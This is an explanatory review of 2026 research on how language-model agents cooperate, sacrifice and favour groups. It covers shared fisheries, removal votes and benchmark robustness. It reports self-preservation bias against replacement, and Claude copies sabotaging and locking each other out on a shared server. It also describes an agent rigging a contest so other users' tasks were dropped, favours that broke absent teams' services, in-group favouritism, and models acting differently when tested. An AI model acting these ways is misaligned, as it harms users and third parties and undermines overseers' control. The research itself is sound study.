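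*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends rules that get agents to reveal private information, including through costly signals such as a seller's warranty. An agent on the lake could leave a deposit that it would lose if it overfished, so that others could believe its promise without having to establish why it keeps it. Cooperation may also spread without every owner's help. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one aligned agent can make untrained agents more cooperative through conversation alone in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a platform that relied on this would still need to know which agent was aligned.

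The approaches in *CoopEval* and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* are less opposed than the titles suggest, and Zhijing Jin co-wrote both papers. The evidence favours rules where agents can observe the relevant behaviour and reward or penalise it. Concern for others matters most where the rules can't apply, which is also where it is hardest to check.

### Who writes the rules for an artificial commons

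Agents already share resources of this kind. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call them artificial commons and give open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as examples. They argue in their ICML 2026 workshop poster that individually well-aligned agents can still produce unsafe results together, so the group needs institutions of its own. They also warn that human societies have developed many ways to make people cooperate, some for the greater good and others as "coercive regimes".

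This could easily happen in the lake example, though the poster doesn't develop the point. Suppose three of the five agents can pass a rule by majority vote. They could limit the other two to 5 tons each and split the remaining 40, taking 13.3 tons apiece. The fishery would last forever at its maximum sustainable yield. Total catch, survival time and compliance rate would all look perfect, and only a measure of equality would reveal the uneven split.

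Requiring everyone's consent prevents this abuse. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, no agent has to accept less than it would get without an agreement. But that protection is weak when the lake would be ruined without one, as with the proposer's 24 tons. Majority rule removes each agent's veto but exposes the minority to abuse. Huang and colleagues' agents ratified their contracts by majority vote, and in the fishing game those contracts could temporarily exclude a member.

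A rule can also be fair to every member and still harm outsiders. If the five agents sold their fish, the fine that protects the lake could also enforce an agreement to catch less in order to raise the price. *CoopEval* warns about such collusion, and Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each arrangement that lists its requirements, guarantees and known safety failures. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want people to have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually design and run them. On the lake, the people who eat the fish would then have a say, along with the owners of the five agents.

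## Agents that give up their own task for the group

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five language-model agents share a lake that eventually can support only four, and they can pass laws that remove a member. A contract can compensate an agent for taking less from the lake, but not for leaving permanently, because an agent that has left is no longer there to receive the compensation.

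### Voting a member off the lake

As before, each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month, from its catch or its savings, to stay in the game. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, so even a full lake can replace only enough fish each month for four agents.

Suppose the lake starts at 56 tons and nobody has savings. If all five agents take 7 tons, 21 remain and grow to 42. After the second month, 7 remain and grow to 14, enough for only two agents. If one agent leaves at the start, the other four can fish for all 12 months. The agent that leaves loses two months of fishing, and the others gain ten each. Leaving is a sacrifice because an agent that stays gets two months if nobody leaves and up to twelve if somebody else does, so a selfish agent would stay whatever it expected the others to do.

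After each harvest, the agents talk, and any of them can write a law as a short computer program that limits catches, moves savings or removes members. A test run shows voters the law's immediate effects, and a majority can then pass it. Almost all removal laws (98%) selected members by a criterion instead of by name, so an author sometimes learned from the test run that its own law would remove it. In the harshest setting, authors without extended reasoning voted for their law 19% of the time when it would remove them, compared with 66% when it would remove somebody else.

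Groups rarely passed laws to remove members. Across three levels of scarcity, groups running on eight different models voted on 366 laws that selected someone for removal in a test run, and passed six. In the harshest setting, they passed 2 of 118. Agents that a law would have removed voted for it 6% of the time, and agents it would have spared did so only 18% of the time, so they were also reluctant to remove others. Some of that reluctance was reasonable, because 91 of the 118 laws in the harshest setting would have removed at least two members when a full lake required removing only one.

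| Version of the harshest game | Groups (of 40) that lasted the year without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 |
| One agent can pass any law | 6 |
| Majority vote, with 100 tons saved in advance | 11 |

The one group that succeeded under an ordinary majority vote did so by removing four of its five members. The agent that wrote the law was among the four, and three of the four voted for it. By then the stock had fallen below 28 tons, a level at which the lake can replace the 7 tons that one agent needs but not the 14 that two need. Removing one member would have been enough if the group had acted while the lake was full. Seven groups removed their first member in the first three months, and in all seven nobody starved and the lake lasted the year. The same was true of one of the six groups that waited until the seventh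 month or later. Groups that act early may also be in better shape to begin with, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Sacrifice looks more successful in the table than it was, because agents removed by their group don't count as starved. With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups removed members. Groups that reached the end of the year in that version had about two members left on average, half the number the lake could have fed. When agents had savings, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing fish. When one agent could pass any law, it enacted every removal law it wrote, but only six groups succeeded, so willingness to remove members was not enough by itself.

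### What changes a vote to leave

In a separate test, the same eight models were asked to vote 5,760 times on a fixed law that removed one named agent. The prompts varied how scarce fish were, whether the law removed the voter or a peer, and which short note, if any, came before the instructions.

Without a note, voters accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when there were just enough, and 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. In that last case, a note praising sacrifice for the community raised acceptance to 91%, and a note about putting one's own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also included a promise that hard choices "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival", so 91% is an upper limit for an appeal to duty alone. The voters also had no history with the group, and no game followed the vote.

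Another experiment used a law from one of the live games and varied when it would take effect. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when a test run named an agent that the law would remove at once, and 55% of the time when it would remove an agent only if the stock fell further. Naming the future victim cut support by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 points if it was a peer. Voters could have used the catches listed on the ballot to work out who was at risk, but much of their apparent willingness to be removed seems to have depended on not working this out.

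The agents' support for removing a peer also depended more on procedure than on what would happen to the peer. It fell by 28 points when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning, and by 10 points when the agents were told that the removed agent would not survive.

### Resisting replacement

Outside the lake scenario, many models favour keeping themselves in use. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave each model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one, and switching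 when it played the new one.

This rate was above 40% for 13 of 23 models, ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. A model could have good reasons to keep an old system, such as the trouble of switching, but those reasons don't depend on which system it is playing. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. The most biased models departed from the outsider's view mainly when they played the old system.

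An instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate of resistance from 77% to 32% for a Qwen3 model that answered directly, and from 33% to 3% for its reasoning version. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one also reduced resistance, while describing it as a competitor increased resistance.

These cases were hypothetical, and a model that argues for the system it has been told to play may be acting rather than protecting itself. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, appearing under its own name, agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Yet the same model never accepted its own removal in the vote on the fixed law unless a note encouraged it, even when the lake could not feed everyone. A model's willingness to be replaced by a better product is evidently a poor guide to whether it would leave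 a group to save the rest.

### Favours that cost a few turns

Agents give up smaller things much more readily. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, with separate programming tasks in a shared set of files. Each can edit only the files it owns, and a reviewer has to approve any change that one agent needs in the other's files. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops responding. If Alice then needs a change in Bob's settings file, she is stuck, but Bob can make it for her without breaking any access rule, and nobody checks whether it harms anyone else.

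Neither agent has a selfish reason to do this. They share no reward, and Bob never needs anything from Alice, so she can't return the favour. Still, across four models, the owner made the change in 47% of tasks. About half of these favours came after a direct request to the owner. In the rest, the owner acted on a request meant for the reviewer.

Choudhury and colleagues then limited how many turns one model, GPT-6-Luna, had for each task when it was in Bob's position:

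| Turns available to the helper | Tasks in which it did the favour |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help when possible | 87% |

With only four turns and no instruction to help, the agent completed 98% of its own tasks. Four turns must have been enough for a favour, since the agent did many once the prompt asked for them. Before that, the model had been putting its own work first and helping with the turns left over. This is generous but hardly a sacrifice, because with 15 turns the helpers also finished nearly all of their own work. The instruction changed the model's priorities, but that would be a sacrifice only if the helper's own task suffered.

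In some of the tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to a third team that took no part in the conversation, though a safe alternative always existed. On these tasks, 44% of the favours harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused such harm at most 1.4% of the time, while the other three models did so 25 to 75% of the time.

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours only from 86% to 61%, because owners kept helping without being asked. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours altogether, but left the agents that depended on those changes stuck.

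### Three tasks that cannot all succeed

An agent that does another a favour can still finish its own task. However, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent could succeed only if the other two gave up theirs. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on one shared server, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

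None of the models yielded at first. They soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The later stages went very differently with newer models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, sometimes after one agent had shut out the others and then let them back in. In many successful runs across the models, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. The experiment is good evidence that Claude models don't give up a claim by default, even to copies of themselves. But it also shows that they can learn within a few hours that the other agents are following instructions too, and then stop fighting.

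In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two handed over the program, giving up their own tasks under a rule they had accepted. The contest was biased against them, and the users who had set those tasks had no say in it.

### Why an agent might risk its own task

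Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 risked failing their own task for a group that was acting against its instructions. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University: the agents may have given in to persuasion, imitated solidarity in the human texts they learned from, or learned to serve a group that shared its reward. The account by Wijk and colleagues suggests a fourth, that many agents believed their own task was already lost.

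Group reward could produce such behaviour. If every agent receives the team's average result, an agent increases its own reward by giving up its own success whenever the others gain more than it loses. For example, if one of five agents gives up a 20% chance of success and thereby raises each of the others' chances by 10 percentage points, the team can expect 0.2 more successes. Small networks have learned similar behaviour. In one of Willis and colleagues' runs, for instance, one agent became a full-time cleaner. An agent trained on group reward might keep behaving this way in a test that scores it individually. But whether OpenAI trained these models on group reward, and whether that caused their behaviour, is conjecture.

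Compliance has more experimental support, at least when the request comes from the prompt. One instruction raised GPT-6-Luna's favours from 0 to 87%, and the Qwen3 models resisted replacement much less once the prompt told them to accept it. The evidence is mixed for requests from peers, who don't have the same authority. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents sought out volunteers and pressed them hard. But among Choudhury and colleagues' agents, owners granted only about half of direct requests, and many helped without being asked. In a small exploratory test with the removal law, threats and promised rewards meant to stop voters from criticising the law had no clear effect on how they voted. Peer pressure probably contributed to the July incident, but compliance doesn't explain help that nobody requested.

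The influence of human examples is also conjecture, and it may be the hardest to test, since every large language model was trained on text about people who gave something up for others. It would fit both the strong effect of the note praising sacrifice and the results of Curvo and colleagues, whose models discussed taking turns with household rubbish but not with fish. But human writing is full of self-interest too, and the voters on the lake followed the selfish note just as readily. Human examples may therefore explain why models can act selflessly or selfishly, but not which way a model will act.

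The incident directly supports the idea that agents give up tasks they believe are lost. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and those recruiting volunteers looked for agents with little of their budget left. An agent with a 2% chance of success loses very little by risking it, so some agents that appeared to make a sacrifice may have given up almost nothing. But having nothing to lose doesn't explain why an agent would help, since it could simply stop. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents also believed the group's work would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

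The votes on the lake also fit this explanation, since agents accepted removal more often when staying was worth less to them. But when fish are scarce, a departure also helps the others more, so these votes can't distinguish the two motives. An experiment could do so by changing an agent's own chance of success while keeping the group's gain the same. If the agent helped more often when its chances were poor, that would support the lost-task explanation. If it helped more when peers asked, even though the group gained nothing, compliance would be the better explanation.

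### Serving the wrong group

In all of these explanations, the agent helps whichever group it happens to be dealing with, which may come at the expense of outsiders. Suppose an agent drops a task worth 1 unit to its owner, and as a result its group gains 3 units and outsiders lose 4. If the agent counts only itself and its group, it calculates a gain of 2, but the overall result is a loss of 2. An agent that is more willing to give up its task will do this kind of harm more often.

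Dafoe and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, warning that agents that cooperate well can harm outsiders and that better cooperative skills can also make agents better at coercion. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. They added that cooperation and coercion are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on coercion, as when a group punishes free-riders. The removal laws on the lake are an example, because a majority could use them, like the unequal catch limits described earlier, just to get more fish for itself. Such a majority could easily get rid of an agent that always accepts its own removal for the good of the group.

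*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examines how an agent decides which group to favour. Eight agents, split into two groups with meaningless names, divided points among themselves for ten rounds. Each agent then had 10 points to keep or to share between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models took part.

A group name alone typically gave an agent's own group an advantage of about 2 points once the agent could keep points for itself. The history of earlier rounds had a much larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points to that advantage in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers who shared only their group name. The favouritism almost disappeared when Chen replaced the history with a scripted one in which groups treated each other equally. If the script showed an agent's own group favouring the other group,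 the agent favoured the other group too.

The earlier rounds also made most models more generous. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points without those rounds, and at most 2.8 with them. So watching group members look after each other can make an agent more willing to give something up and more partial about who receives it. A group with harmful aims might also win over a newcomer by letting it see how members treat each other, but this is an extrapolation, since the agents in this study risked only points in a single decision.

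Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided points almost equally between the groups. But GPT-6 Astra took sides when it was given a scripted history of two groups that each favoured their own members, so a model that splits points evenly in one setting can still take sides in another. An individual's conduct can also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group.

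A group can also be a family of products. Migliarini and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had better published results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which system to buy might think it was impartial because it was willing to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro. But the model may have favored its developer's products, or it may have learned from its training data which models belong together.

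An agent owes its effort to the people it works for before its peers. Bob can spend a spare turn on Alice without taking anything from his own user. The two agents that lost the contest on Anthropic's server gave up tasks that belonged to the users who had set them. Agents that stopped and asked a person left the decision to people.

People outside the conversation are harder to protect, because an agent may not know they exist. Choudhury and colleagues tried using an automatic check to tell GPT-6-Luna agents, after each task, exactly which change had broken another team's service. Favours rose from 77.5% to 87% of tasks that contained a trap, while the share of favours that caused harm fell from 44% to 21%. Most of the harm was therefore not a necessary result of helping, but about one favour in five still broke something for a team that had no chance to object.

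## What tests of cooperation can show about deployed agents

Most evidence about restraint in AI agents comes from games and simulations that researchers built to study it. Someone deciding whether to let five agents share a real computing budget needs to know whether those results apply to deployed agents. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

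### The case against simulated dilemmas

Her first complaint is that the games are too simple. A prisoner's dilemma offers two moves with known payoffs, while an agent bargaining for a customer has to work out what the other side wants and persuade it. Results from the Concordia contest, which tested agents in haggling, strikes and other situations described in ordinary language, suggest that this difference matters. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these demands in a scenario: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. But results from richer games are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail through poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

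Cooperation also depends on how the prompt is worded and formatted. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph, but only 23.0% when it was written as a bullet list. A researcher who tried only one format could have published either result as a finding about GPT-5.2. In the votes on leaving the shrinking lake, the wording of one short note also determined whether nearly all voters accepted their own removal or hardly any did.

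Well-known games probably appear in the models' training data, so a model may repeat what people usually write about them. Tilli gives no measurements of this effect. Curvo and colleagues' household rubbish game offers indirect evidence, because several models that ruined the lake did well when much the same problem had a different story. But the difference could come from how the models respond to chores rather than from memory of a famous game. A cleaner test would use the same payoffs in several stories, some familiar and some newly invented.

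A weak strategist can look cooperative because it hasn't found a way to gain by defecting. Llama's agents, for example, defended their generous contributions to a public good with faulty arithmetic, and most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested gave up some of their payoff to prevent a disaster that couldn't happen. Tilli worries that such results give false reassurance, since a more capable successor may find the profitable move. A tester can partly check whether an agent cooperates only because it has missed that move by telling it to maximise its own payoff and seeing whether it then finds it.

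Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tilli cites several papers on this, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). She thinks the risk is greatest when a simulation looks nothing like agents' current work, which is true of a fishing village. The shared code files that Choudhury and colleagues used look much more like ordinary work. None of this shows how much recognising a test changes an agent's restraint. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same choice in an obvious test and in a realistic task.

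### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes studying the properties that make an agent easy or hard to cooperate with. Researchers would use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent has each property, and separately establish how that property affects the outcome for a group. Her list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five clusters: motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, social norms, and strategy. Five of the 27 properties directly concern restraint. The last column of the table below shows how a tester might measure each of these on the fishing lake.

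| Property | What the tester wants to know | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Will the agent benefit others at a material cost to itself? | Offer it an extra ton whose cost falls entirely on its neighbours. |
| Impartiality | Does it favour some partners for irrelevant reasons? | Compare its catch beside two models that behave alike but come from different companies. |
| Time discounting | How much less does it value later rewards? | Find how many tons next month it would accept instead of one now. |
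| Trustworthiness | Does it keep commitments that have become costly? | Let it promise to take 10 tons, then make 11 more profitable. |
| Exploitability | How easily can others take advantage of it? | Measure what a neighbour gains by overfishing, and whether the agent responds. |

The list also includes coercion and deception, because Tilli does not claim that every property on it is desirable. She also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can deceive its neighbours may rarely do so.

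Time discounting shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 9 hours of computing time now and 10 next month, and makes similar choices about money and storage. Its monthly discount factor γ is then 0.9. Now put it on the lake in the version where nobody restores the stock and the agents take half of what they find each month, in equal shares. With five agents, taking one extra ton costs the taker 0.2 tons in every later month. If the fishing has no fixed end, a selfish agent does better to hold back when:

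0.2 × γ / (1 − γ) > 1

Holding back in a group of five requires γ, the measure of an agent's patience, to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. In a group of n agents the threshold is n / (n + 1), which is about 0.91 for a group of ten. The tester can therefore predict that an agent with γ between these two thresholds will hold back in a group of five and overfish in a group of ten. To show that patience is the cause, the tester would also need agents that differ only in γ.

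Such predictions can fail, as on the energy reserve, where impatience alone couldn't explain how Grok's agents behaved. Properties can also interact. On the five-agent lake, when one agent takes the extra ton, the other four together lose 0.8 tons a month. If the agent gives their losses a quarter of the weight of its own, the threshold for γ falls from 0.83 to 0.71. An agent with γ = 0.8 would then hold back, although a test of its patience alone would predict overfishing. With 27 properties, 351 pairs might interact, and researchers can't test them all.

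Tilli herself raises a related objection, that earlier analysis may become obsolete if researchers have neglected or badly defined an important property. She replies that simulations can be used to test predictions made from the measured properties, rather than as the evaluation itself. This is a good use for a simulation, since a failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the list of properties or the measurements, though not what. However, a prediction that succeeds in one simulation may still fail in deployment.

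The votes on removal pose a harder problem for her approach. If one sentence can change an agent's willingness to leave by that much, the agent may not have a single level of altruism to measure. A tester could report how altruism varies across contexts, but would then need many realistic scenarios again, which the list of properties was partly meant to avoid.

### Partners the agent has never met

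Even a well-designed simulation reveals little about exploitability if every agent is a copy of the same model. For example, if an agent always takes 10 tons of fish from a lake, a self-play test would measure its catch among equally restrained neighbours, but not how much it would lose if its neighbours overfished.

Melting Pot, a collection of games for agents that learn by trial and reward, tests agents alongside background players they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the background players used in the test. In the waste-clearing game Cleanup, for instance, one background player cleans only if others do. In a resident test, the agents under test are in the majority, and the test usually measures whether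 they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In a visitor test, they are in the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.

Agents sometimes do better by resisting a rival's claim than by giving way. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a game in which eight agents under test meet one stranger that claims as much land as it can. The eight often do best to disable it early and then divide the land among themselves. But overly aggressive agents do very badly in Melting Pot's universalisation test.

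The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test, so agents can score well by taking from the background players. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the background players' average reward as well. This matters for deployment, where the other players may be people.

Scores usually run from 0 for the worst agent tried to 1 for the best. Agents trained on a shared reward scored lower overall than selfish ones, but in the game Cleanup they were the only ones that did significantly better than agents that moved at random. The scale can be misleading. In the game Coins, every trained agent appeared to do well because the random agent did so badly, but none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

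A later contest used 51 Melting Pot scenarios that the entrants had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 1.2, where anything above 1 beats the best earlier baseline. This improvement may not reflect better cooperation. The paper's estimates of what each entry was good at show that the high scorers stood out mainly in situations that required none of the labelled cooperative abilities. The winner had also used hand-written rules for particular games. Some entries with lower scores seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions.

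Tešić and colleagues also found the kind of bad specification that worries Tilli. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, choosing from 16. Three labels (choosing partners, working under time pressure and ostracism) applied to exactly the same scenarios, and the labels for teaching and sanctioning also matched each other, so no analysis of the scores could tell the abilities within either group apart. After removing duplicates and labels that weren't associated with lower scores, the researchers had seven labels left.

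The Concordia contest tested how language model agents deal with unfamiliar partners. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, all 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could write only the code around it, such as code for memory and planning. Their agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, agree on a pub, form an alliance between villages and play small games on a reality show. The final test used 14 new scenarios with new partners.

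The agents' average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five agents clearly beat a standard "rational" agent. Average scores approached 0.9 in one scenario but were low in most. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents to those scenarios. The agents were built on Gemma 2, a 2024 model, so the 0.43 is a poor guide to current models. The drop from practice to test is more worrying, because developers could tune agents built on a stronger model to familiar scenarios just as easily.

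The best Concordia agents differed from the rational baseline mostly in persuasion. Persuasion can help a group agree on a limit, but a persuasive agent could also talk its neighbours into restraint that benefits only the agent. A buyer would want to see the partners' results as well as the agent's own.

### Auditing the simulation itself

Even when a test uses unfamiliar partners, its result can depend on whether the prompt is a paragraph or a list. In a May 2026 position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness checks support. In their view, exploring an idea requires modest checks, explaining why something happens requires more, and recommending a policy requires the most.

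Their October results show why checking one model isn't enough. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between versions of the same two-agent prisoner's dilemma. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What the researchers varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
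| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Self-play made the effect of persona format larger for three of the four models and smaller for the fourth, DeepSeek. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a bullet list shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. This is probably because each copy reacts to the other's defections, so a small initial difference grows.

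In an audit, as Ye and colleagues describe it, researchers vary the simulated system and the way they present a fixed situation to the agents. The system includes the model, the agents' goals and memory, who can see and do what, and the size of the group. The presentation includes the format, wording and order of the instructions, and the way agents see past events. Before running the audit, researchers state their claim, choose the changes and decide which results would uphold the claim. They then report what happened and limit the claim accordingly.

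How much a change in the test conditions matters depends on the claim. If a rule protects the lake when the fish population doubles each month but fails when it grows more slowly, the claim holds only for fast-growing stocks. If the rule fails when the prompt is reformatted as a list, the original result was probably due to the prompt's format rather than the rule.

Full audits are expensive, and Ye and colleagues accept that no study can vary everything. They suggest concentrating on choices that could produce the claimed effect, trying several alternatives for each, and using more than one model family. Their own results suggest that even this may not be enough. In their simulation of a social network, the number of recommended posts affected GPT-5.2's results in May but not in October, while the agents' activity level affected them in October but not in May.

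### Assessing one claimed design

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* claims that when fish are plentiful, groups do better if agents can write and vote on their own laws. Without laws, 21 of 40 groups lasted the year with nobody starving, compared with 30 with laws. A designer might want to act on this claim, so the table compares what Rehm reports with what a designer would still need to know.

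| | Reported | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | The same models and random seeds, with discussion but no laws | A fixed limit of 10 tons; equally long deliberation without the power to pass laws |
| Partners | Copies of one model | One overfisher among four copies; one copy among four unfamiliar agents |
| Shocks | A lake whose capacity shrinks to 65 or 56 tons | A sudden loss of fish, followed by a chance to recover |
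| Measures | Survival, catch, inequality and number of agents left | The number of successful groups that kept all five members |
| Costs to the agent | Group averages | Each agent's catch with and without laws; removals by vote |
| Prompt | One version for the full game | The same game with the instructions reworded and reformatted |

The baseline is fair but limited. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs, only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. If the same pattern held in twice as many runs, the corrected figure would be about 1%, so a larger experiment could settle the question with fairly little extra work.

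A test showing that the laws helped would not reveal why. Drafting and testing a law also makes agents think about the lake for longer, which may be enough to improve their choices. The power to pass laws would add little if groups that only deliberated did as well. If a fixed limit of 10 tons did as well, a designer who knew the size of the lake could impose one instead.

The benefit of laws mostly disappeared under scarcity. When capacity fell to 65 tons, two of 40 groups succeeded with laws and two without, and at 56 tons laws barely helped. A sudden loss could be worse, because laws stay in force from month to month and a catch limit set for a full lake may be far too high for a damaged one.

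When fish were plentiful, the average agent doesn't seem to have lost any catch. The groups' total catch rose from 67% to 76% of the possible maximum, or from about 80 to 91 tons per agent over the year. Obeying the laws may therefore have been in most agents' own interest rather than a sacrifice. But the average could have risen even if one agent lost half its catch to a law or the others voted it out. In deployment, such an agent might leave its owner's work unfinished, so the designer also needs to know how the worst-off agent did.

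Rehm acknowledges that the results could change with a different prompt or memory design, even though the study used eight models and matched seeds. The effect of laws also varied by model. When fish were plentiful, laws helped five of the eight models and hurt one, Mistral Small 4. Ye and colleagues' audit has four possible verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive. On the present evidence, even the claim that self-made laws help when fish are plentiful is inconclusive.
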